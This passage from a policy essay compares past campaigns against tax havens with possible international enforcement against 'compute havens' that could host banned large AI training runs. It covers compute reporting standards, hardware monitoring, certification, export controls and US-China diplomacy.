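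The calculation may overstate the problem. Better enforcement also deters people from trying, so *n* should fall along with *q*. If there are only two attempts and each has a 99% chance of being stopped, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 2%. There are far fewer sites capable of a large training run than bank accounts, so inspectors could give each one much more attention. A violation of the agreement also need not cause a catastrophe, particularly if governments set the limit well below what they think is dangerous. Even a delay of a few years might give governments time to prepare.

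A single violation of an agreement against dangerous AI systems can spread beyond the haven where it happened. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can copy them, and closing the data centre afterwards would not remove the copies. Such agreements therefore need to prevent violations, whereas a tax authority that finds a hidden account five years late can still collect the tax with interest.

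### How cheaper training weakens the physical limit

The main advantage an AI agreement would have over the tax campaigns is that AI needs so much hardware, but this advantage shrinks every year. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes how developers also keep finding better algorithms and training data, which let them reach the same ability with fewer operations.

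If a system takes 10^26 operations to train today and better methods cut that by two-thirds each year, the number of chips needed to train it in 100 days also falls by two-thirds each year, even if chips don't improve.

| Years from now | Operations needed | GB300 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 11,600 | 25 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3,900 | 8 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1,300 | 3 MW |
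| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 430 | 0.9 MW |

After three years, the run would fit in six racks, and Vanuatu could host it. The rate of improvement is an assumption, and an agreement that also restricted research on training methods might slow it. The most powerful systems at that time would probably still need very large sites, because leading developers use better methods to train stronger models as well as to train equivalent models with less computing power.

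Which data centres governments must inspect under an agreement depends on whether a system is dangerous because it is ahead of all others or because of what it can do. If the danger comes from being ahead, inspectors can concentrate on the largest sites. If a system with a certain ability is dangerous whenever somebody builds it, a limit fixed at 10^26 operations would, after a year, miss a version built with fewer operations. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would require them to inspect smaller data centres in more countries.

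## Identifying, reporting and reviewing AI compute on the tax model

The tax campaigns relied on reports from banks, reviews of governments and criteria for identifying havens. Researchers have proposed AI versions of the reports and reviews, but there are no agreed criteria for identifying an AI haven.

### Draft criteria for an AI haven

Suppose a group of countries bans unlicensed training runs above 10^26 operations and wants to know which outsiders might host them. Adapting the OECD's four factors of 1998 would give something like this:

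- no binding rule on the activity that the agreement restricts
- no effective exchange of information with other governments about who uses the compute
- hidden owners or customers
- data centres that serve only foreign developers

The last factor is ring-fencing, which replaces the OECD's substantial-activity test. Every compute haven would pass that test because a data centre is a substantial activity.

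A hypothetical island state of 300,000 people has cheap geothermal power, no AI law and one 60-megawatt data centre. A holding company owns the site and rents it to foreign developers. With about 28,600 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, the data centre could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 40 days. A large AI power that stayed outside the agreement would have far more chips.

| Factor | Island state | Large AI power |
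|---|---|---|
| No binding rule | Yes | Yes |
| No information sharing | Yes | Partly, since it shares with allies |
| Hidden owners or customers | Yes | Owners are public, most customers are not |
| Serves only foreign developers | Yes | No |

The island looks like the worse offender partly because of the ring-fencing factor, although the large power could host many more forbidden runs. The island has no developers of its own, so its data centre can only serve foreigners. If one local start-up rented a few chips, the island would no longer meet the ring-fencing factor, even though nothing important would have changed.

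The lack of a binding rule is a poor test for an AI haven on its own, because most of the world lacks one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no leading AI developer. Only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and outside the EU, none required a developer to evaluate its model. Many countries have no such rule because they have nobody to apply it to, much as Vanuatu had no income tax.

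A better test would be whether a country hosts enough compute for a forbidden run and has no binding rule against one. Secrecy and ring-fencing would then be evidence of intent. This test would rightly put the large AI power at the top of the list, but the EU's treatment of the United States suggests that governments would find a reason to leave it off.

Information sharing also needs a test that officials can check. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries partly on whether they have signed an AI cooperation arrangement with another country and whether they have taken part in joint investigations or similar cooperation since 2024. The investigations are better evidence, because signing a memorandum takes a government little effort, just as signing treaties with Greenland took tax havens little effort.

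### What governments collect now

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and also covers safety incidents.

The US executive order of 2023 went further by also requiring the owners of hardware to report computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. The imaginary island's data centre, with a theoretical maximum of about 7 × 10^19, would have fallen just below that threshold even on American soil. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Commerce Department had also proposed in 2024 that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers.

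Outside testing is mostly voluntary. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in their sample had the power to act on what they discovered.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU, the United States and Britain have relied on developers' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical means of checking them. All three are like a tax authority that receives tax returns but no reports from banks to check them against.

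### A reporting standard for compute

No international standard requires chip sellers and cloud providers to report on their customers. One modelled on the CRS could work like this:

| Who reports | About whom | What | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sellers | Buyers, including later buyers of used chips | Serial numbers, chip type, destination and the buyer's real owners | Their own government, which informs the host country and the treaty body |
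| Cloud providers and data centre owners | Customers above a threshold, including their own AI teams | Identity, real owners, chip-hours, largest cluster used and stated purpose | The host government, which informs the customer's home government |
| Host governments | All data centres above a set size | Total capacity and total use | The treaty body |

If the agreement bans unlicensed runs above 10^26 operations, a sensible reporting threshold might be a tenth of that. A GB300 performs about 3.6 × 10^18 useful operations an hour, so a customer would cross the threshold after 2.8 million chip-hours. A French developer that rented 2,000 chips on the island would reach it in 58 days. The data centre's operator would report the developer to the island's government, which would tell France, and France could check whether the developer had a licence.

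The customer checks could follow *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), which proposes that cloud providers collect a company's registration details, the names of its directors and the identity of anyone who controls it or owns at least 25%. Providers would verify these against government registries, ask what the compute was for, and look into any customer that sublet its chips. Without that last check, a developer could hide behind a reseller, as the surgeon hid behind a shell company. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that providers should refuse large amounts of compute to customers they have not verified, and that regulators should inspect the providers' logs.

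Customers could try to stay under the threshold by splitting a job among several providers. Egan and Heim describe how bank customers did this when American banks had to report transactions above $10,000. A developer could divide 10^26 operations among 11 data centres and stay below 10^25 at each. Long distances between chips slow training down, but Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. American antitrust law may also prevent competing providers from comparing customer lists, so a government would have to add up the reports. It could catch more splitting by lowering the threshold, but it would then have to collect data on many more customers.

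Chip sellers' reports would give governments a check they don't have on banks. Suppose sellers report that 20,000 GB300s went to a haven. Those chips can run for 175 million chip-hours a year. If data centres report 120 million chip-hours of customer use and 30 million of idle time, 25 million are unaccounted for, enough for about 9 × 10^25 operations. The treaty body would know that something was wrong without trusting the haven. But in a haven with ten times as many chips, the same gap would be only 1.4% of the total and could be an ordinary record-keeping error.

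The largest developers often own their data centres or work closely with the companies that do. *Governing Through the Cloud* would apply the same duties to a company's internal use of compute, but the company would then be reporting on itself. Chip sales records and inspections matter most in these cases.

### What a cloud provider can know about a workload

Cloud providers already record which type of chips a customer uses and for how long, because they charge for them, and a customer can hardly falsify the bill. Providers also record power use and traffic between computers, which differ between training a model and running it. They generally do not see the customer's code or data. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, a provider could therefore estimate the number of operations and probably recognise a large training run, but could not tell what data the customer used or whether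 it ran a required safety test.

Software can recognise training quite well when the customer isn't trying to hide it. Ansari reports 95% accuracy across ten model designs in one dataset. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings. From the power draw alone, they distinguished training from running a model, and both from other computing, with 97% accuracy. An inspector could own such a probe, so the data centre could not feed it false readings through software. But someone would have to install it, and a result from one chip may not carry over to a cluster of thousands.

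A detector that is 97% accurate would still produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, 20 of which are training runs, and the detector misclassifies 3% of each kind. It would flag about 19 training runs and wrongly flag about 29 other jobs. Inspectors could use the flags to decide whom to question, but not as proof of a violation.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, suggest a way to handle uncertain measurements when taxing the text that AI models process and produce. Cloud providers would audit AI companies' usage and report the tax due. If the first audit failed, they would assume an average amount of usage, and if that didn't work, they would carry out a more intrusive audit. A compute standard could similarly count all of a customer's chip-hours as training unless the customer showed otherwise, which would give honest customers a reason to supply better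 evidence.

### Which monitoring tools are ready

Ansari rates 20 hardware-level tools for governing AI by how close they are to use. The ones that matter most for a reporting standard fall into these groups:

| Readiness | Tools | What they could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Billing records, power metering, site inspections | Chip-hours for each customer and the rough size of a site |
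| Needs engineering work | Customer identification, a chip registry, location checks by software | Who rents the chips and where the chips are |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant counters in chips, cryptographic proof of training | How many operations a chip performed and what a run did, even if its owner lies |
| Speculative | Approval of each training run by several governments | That nobody started a large run alone |

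A location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

A reporting standard could therefore start with tools that exist or are close to ready, as long as most companies are fairly honest, but a treaty between rivals needs the tools furthest from use. Nvidia's H100 chip can already count its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, and a chip's owner could tamper with them. Ansari quotes estimates of 18 months to four years to develop secure hardware, and another four years for it to spread widely. If companies started in January 2027, governments could rely on secure hardware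 between the middle of 2032 and the start of 2035. Older chips might still be in use then.

Reports on training also miss the harm people can do with a finished model. *Beyond Training* (2026) applies the same ratings to tools for overseeing models in use. It rates proof that a model ran inside a secure part of a chip as a near-term prospect, and cryptographic proof that a particular computation produced a particular answer as still needing research.

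### Privacy and trade secrets

Privacy is a selling point for cloud companies. Egan and Heim note that some have designed services so that they cannot see customers' data, and that customers would resist any rule that changed this. The reporting standard could avoid the problem by using only the customer's identity and bill. But the bill does not show why a company needed the chips, so a government that wants to know will have to ask for more information. Ansari concludes that perfect privacy and perfect verification are "fundamentally in tension".

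Trade secrets are a harder problem for AI than for tax. France learns nothing of commercial value when Singapore reports a French resident's savings. But a government that learns a foreign developer has just used 50 million chip-hours can infer that a new model is probably coming and roughly how much computing went into it, and may tell a competitor at home. One solution is to send named reports only to the customer's home government and give the treaty body only national totals. The treaty body could ask for names when the totals didn't add up or when the home government was outside the agreement.

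Ansari also reports warnings that oppressive governments could misuse a chip registry and that large AI companies could turn the rules against smaller rivals. A high threshold gives some protection, since at an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour, a customer would have to spend about $11 million before anyone reported it. But the privacy objection would get stronger if governments lowered the threshold to keep up with cheaper training. If they cut it by two-thirds a year, after three years it would cover customers who spend about $400,000, including many universities and ordinary businesses.

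### Certifying countries instead of companies

Reports are reliable only if governments collect them properly, so governments also need reviewing. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, much as the Global Forum rates them. It would check whether a country had adopted minimum standards in law and could enforce them. The proposal excludes military AI.

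Trager and colleagues borrow from three existing systems. In aviation, a UN agency audits how well each country supervises its airlines and publishes the results, and the United States can bar a country's airlines if their government supervises them poorly. In shipping, another UN agency audits governments, and ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that do badly. The Financial Action Task Force, which runs the money-laundering blacklist, reviews a country's laws and measures 11 outcomes to see whether the laws work.

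A certified country would license large AI models, the firms that train them and data centres with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips. A data centre could not serve unlicensed developers. It would have to account for every advanced chip it bought and report customers who trained the most capable models. Members could refuse to buy AI products from uncertified countries or to sell them chips, and could make such trade rules a condition of certification.

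Certification clearly helps small states, which may not be able to afford an AI regulator. The imaginary island could ask the organisation to inspect its data centre, and would only have to enforce the findings. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who compared his agency's work to inspecting lifts. People trust a certificate from an outside inspector more than one from the building's owner.

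But the proposal leaves inspection of the most advanced developers to their own governments. Trager and colleagues chose this to protect secrets, since international inspectors might learn how to build the systems they inspect. They suggest that governments share sensitive information with a few trusted officials, as they do with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and concede that this will not always be enough. By Blix's reasoning, rivals have little reason to trust a certificate that rests on an AI power's inspection of its own companies. The arrangement might be good enough for ordinary safety standards, but it is much weaker for a ban that a single secret training run could defeat.

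Speed is another weakness if the organisation copies the Global Forum's year-long reviews. The island needs only 40 days for a forbidden run.

### Treaty proposals of 2025 and 2026

More recent proposals put inspectors closer to the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would make countries locate and count their large clusters of AI chips within 120 days and move them into monitored sites. Countries would have to give at least 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within their own borders. Inspectors would have access to the sites, transport hubs and records, and the draft suggests they should be able to reach any site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. The draft takes some of these ideas from START I, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged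 the locations of their strategic weapons.

Under these terms, inspectors could reach the island well before a 40-day run ended. They would still need a reason to go there, or enough staff to visit every site regularly. Ansari considers inspections ready for use but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Ansari recommends that any hardware inspectors leave behind show evidence of tampering, since no device can resist a determined government indefinitely.

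*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that a treaty must also specify which chips it covers. The paper considers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether somebody could use consumer graphics cards to break an agreement. Tax officials faced a similar problem when people moved money into property and crypto-assets that the CRS did not cover.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Belfield proposes an international AI agency and a non-proliferation treaty for advanced chips. Belfield also proposes a more modest first step, in which national AI testing institutes would develop common methods by working together. The British and American institutes had already agreed to exchange staff and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. This cooperation needs no treaty, but it covers only models that developers let the institutes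 test.

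## Which pressures would move a compute haven

Inspectors can enter the imaginary island's data centre only if its government lets them in, and a government outside an AI agreement hasn't promised to do so. The agreement's members would have to put pressure on the island, or on the companies that do business there. Governments put pressure on tax havens by naming them, prosecuting their banks, threatening to cut those banks off from American markets, and taxing payments to the havens. Each of these measures worked only under certain conditions, and some of those conditions hold better for compute than others.

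### Naming the haven

Blacklists seem to have worked best on centres whose clients cared about their reputations. Some AI developers also care about theirs. Nussbaum notes that the most effective AI systems tend to belong to large firms with much to lose, but expects such systems to spread to smaller and less constrained organisations. A developer that goes abroad for a forbidden training run probably no longer worries about its reputation.

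Lenders may be easier to scare, but a small rise in interest rates would matter little to the site's owner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt American AI data centre takes in nearly $200 million a month when it starts running at full capacity. At that rate, the island's 60-megawatt site would take in about $1.4 billion a year. If its owner had borrowed $2 billion and a blacklisting added one percentage point to the interest rate, the listing would cost $20 million a year, or about 1.4% of revenue.

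A listing could do more damage before the site is finished. If nervous lenders delayed the project by three months, the owner would lose about $107 million, based on the same researchers' estimate for delays.

### Prosecuting the companies

UBS gave in because it could not do without dollars. Most data centre owners and large developers have similar ties to the United States, since they buy American chips, borrow from international banks and sell to customers in rich countries. Prosecutors would have much less hold over a developer that had moved its staff and money to the haven.

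In one respect, a data centre is an easier target than a Swiss bank, because its owner can usually end a customer's contract even if the host government objects. UBS needed the Swiss government's help to hand over its clients' names.

But prosecutors need a crime to charge. They accused UBS of conspiring to defraud the United States of tax, whereas the members of an AI agreement would first have to outlaw unlicensed training by their companies abroad. Prosecutors would also need evidence, probably from an insider like Birkenfeld.

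The slowness of prosecution is a worse problem. UBS reached its first settlement more than seven months after the July 2008 court order against it, while the island's data centre could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 40 days. The threat of prosecution might deter such a run, but a case opened after the run began would almost certainly come too late to stop it.

### Cutting off the supply of chips

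A compute haven can't make its own advanced chips, so it depends on foreign suppliers for them, much as UBS depended on the United States for dollars. This dependence is the closest match between the two cases, and the United States has already started to use it as leverage.

Since 2009, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had held that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore train models in Malaysian data centres. In November, BIS (2026) published a rule meant to stop companies from getting round the controls this way.

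Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the US rule on advanced chips. Anyone in the world who supplies chips covered by the rule now needs an American licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance". An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, which would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. Linked data centres count as one, so an owner can't stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's work between them.

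Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass them on. It exempts most sales there to American-owned companies.

Like FATCA, the rule puts pressure on companies directly and doesn't need the host government's consent. An AI agreement could copy it by replacing "companies based in China" with "developers without a licence". But the current rule is meant to keep computing power from a rival, and it leaves an American company free to train whatever it likes in Malaysia.

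It also does little about finished models. In the same rule, BIS abolished an export category for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

### Taxing or barring what the haven sells

EU members can tax a royalty paid to Vanuatu because the paying company's accounts show where the money went. A model trained in a haven is harder to trace. It may reach customers through a website, inside another company's software or as a downloaded file, and it may contain nothing that shows where the developer trained it.

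One answer is to collect the tax where people use the model, so that a developer could not escape it by moving its computers. Irwin and colleagues propose such a tax on tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

Faivre and Cen (2026) warn in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that taxing the electricity or water data centres use might lead AI companies to move computation abroad. They add that it is hard to say which activities count as AI, since the electricity that runs a search engine, for example, may indirectly produce training data.

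A government could turn the token tax into a sanction by charging it only on models trained without a licence. But Irwin and colleagues would exempt sales between businesses. Suppose a developer on the island sells $100 million of AI services a year to consumers in Europe, and $400 million to European software companies that build the model into their products. A 30% tax would cost the developer $30 million with the exemption and $150 million without it. A serious sanction would have to cover the business sales, and the software companies would have to disclose whose models they used. Even then, the tax would not affect a developer that kept the model for its own use or gave the weights away.

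### The island under pressure

Suppose the United States, China and most other large economies have agreed to ban unlicensed training runs above 10^26 operations, but one island has not joined the agreement. The island has a data centre with 28,600 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, all bought before the agreement took effect. The data centre's owner also runs two others in Europe. A developer from a member country moves its key staff to the island and rents the whole site for 40 days for about $160 million.

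The island's government earns much less than the site's owner. If it sells electricity to the site at 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, it receives about $32 million a year, and a fee of 2% of the site's revenue adds $29 million. The total is roughly $60 million a year, or $200 for each of the island's 300,000 people. The members could try the following measures.

| Measure | Cost to the members | Effect on the island, the owner or the developer |
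|---|---|---|
| Blacklist the island | Almost nothing | The owner pays perhaps $20 million a year more in interest |
| Threaten to prosecute the owner | Months of legal work | The owner probably evicts the developer to protect its European business |
| Stop all chip sales to the island | A small loss of sales for Nvidia | The site's revenue falls to about $370 million a year after three years |
| Ban the model from members' markets | Companies must trace the models they use | The developer loses most of its customers, if it wanted any |
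| Pay the island to close the site | At least $60 million a year | The island loses nothing, and other states may want the same deal |

The chip embargo would ruin the business long before it made the data centre harmless. If 5% of the chips fail each year, about 24,500 would still work after three years, and the forbidden run would take 47 days instead of 40. If chips keep improving at the recent rate Epoch AI reports, new ones elsewhere would by then provide 3.3 times as much computing per dollar. If rents fell in proportion, the data centre would lose about three-quarters of its revenue.

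Paying the island looks surprisingly cheap, and it fits Elsayyad and Konrad's assumption that governments buy havens out. But it would give every other small country with spare electricity a reason to build a data centre in the hope of a similar payment.

Threatening the owner is probably the best of the five measures in this case, though only because the owner has something to lose in Europe. If it owned only the island site, it might keep the developer.

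An evicted developer could not quickly build a replacement site. Construction would take about 22 months even in the United Arab Emirates, and a delay that long would cost a 60-megawatt site roughly $600 million over its lifetime. Moving the chips would be faster, since they fill only about 400 racks, but the destination would need to have 60 megawatts of power and enough cooling ready.

Renting would be even faster, so the developer's most likely destination is a larger country outside the agreement that already has plenty of chips and asks customers few questions. The members could make this harder by selling chips only to countries that accept inspections and report on their customers. They would have to set these terms before the chips left the factory, because afterwards they would have little to withhold except replacements.

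### If a large power supplies the chips

If China stays outside the agreement and sells chips to the island, the embargo becomes much weaker, because the owner can still replace and add hardware.

China has begun to offer countries this alternative. Huawei, its leading maker of AI chips, started renting clusters of its Ascend 950 chips to overseas customers on 30 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei says it designed the system to keep a training run going for 40 days.

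A country with two suppliers competing for its business has little reason to fear that either will refuse to sell. Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026) reports that Malaysia is leaning towards Huawei chips for a $494 million computing project despite strong opposition from the Trump administration. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei has bid to supply 2,008 chips to Egypt, and that the US State Department has responded by putting together a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft.

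The Egyptian order is small, however. Even if Huawei's chips were as fast as GB300s, a generous assumption, 2,008 of them would take 19 months to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. For now, Chinese chips would be more useful to a haven that rented out modest amounts of computing than to one that wanted to host the largest training runs.

China's own export rules would probably not hinder a compute haven. In October 2026 China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), these include some designs for advanced chips. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad. But it does not cover access over the internet, and it promises simpler licensing for Chinese companies that run their own computing centres overseas, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip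 on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

The other measures would weaken too. The developer could sell its model in China, and the data centre's owner could borrow from Chinese banks. UBS, by contrast, had no alternative to the dollar. The members' dispute would really be with China, which would not yield to pressure that might move an island of 300,000 people.

### The argument that the model fails

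The tax campaigns pressed small states and largely spared big ones. No government penalised the United States for staying out of the CRS. Its absence left a large gap, but the CRS still covered more than 100 jurisdictions. Sparing big states could leave a larger gap in an AI agreement, because the United States and China together have about four-fifths of the world's AI compute. If both stayed out, the agreement would miss most of the world's AI compute even if pressure worked on every other country.

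It is also unclear who could press the United States or China. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips that American companies use, but it relies on the United States for its defence. Chatham House (2026), a British foreign policy institute, argues that the United States and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation and that coordination is currently "close to impossible". On this view, a campaign against compute havens would put pressure on a few small countries while the most dangerous work continued in the United States and China.

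The tax model describes a later stage, after the major powers have agreed on what to demand. The OECD's campaign stalled in 2001, when the United States withdrew much of its support, and havens gave in after the G20 reached agreement in 2009. If the United States and China accepted limits on their own developers, the remaining problem of havens would look much like the one the G20 faced. It would also be easier in one respect, because the two powers and their allies control nearly all the advanced chips.

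They might also enforce AI rules more seriously than they enforced tax rules. The United States could gain foreign deposits by staying out of the CRS, but a country that had restrained its own AI companies would gain nothing from letting a haven's developer overtake them. The November chip rule suggests that the United States will police data centres in other countries when it thinks a rival benefits from them.

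The reply seems right, but it assumes the agreement that would be hardest to get. In the history of tax havens, outside pressure has never made a large power accept a rule it strongly opposed. The American exemption from the minimum tax in January 2026 is closer to a case of a large power getting others to change the rule. Arms control would be a better guide to bringing the United States and China into an AI agreement.

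An agreement could also include only the United States or only China. Lancieri and colleagues expect governments to weigh the risk of companies shopping for lax rules against the risk of a fragmented market, and this may push governments towards clubs of countries with similar interests. An American-led club could put strong pressure on a haven that depended on Nvidia, but much less on one supplied by Huawei. Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a coalition of democracies that would share standards for reporting AI incidents, but its main purpose is to keep the largest share of the world's AI computing in democratic countries, which gives China little reason to cooperate.

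An AI disaster could change the politics, as the 2008 financial crisis did for tax havens. Chatham House advises states and companies to prepare for an AI crisis now and plan how to use it to start coordinating. But governments might not be able to undo the harm from an AI system, whereas the tax campaigners could recover some of the lost money after 2008.

### AI diplomacy in December 2026

No binding international agreement limits how powerful an AI system a developer may train, and the United States and China have only begun talks on AI. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with a round planned for November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House calls this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz,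 *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

The broader agreements so far are voluntary. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, but set no limits on such AI. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised to define which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it, but neither can bind governments or companies.

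Britain's plan is the most relevant because it will use the G20, which threatened tax havens in 2009. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check developers' work, and that AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of "bad actors". Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

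In 2009 the G20 already had a standard for exchanging tax information, which the OECD had spent years negotiating, and the United States supported it. The Manchester Compact has neither advantage yet. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can lead the effort but needs the support of both the United States and China.
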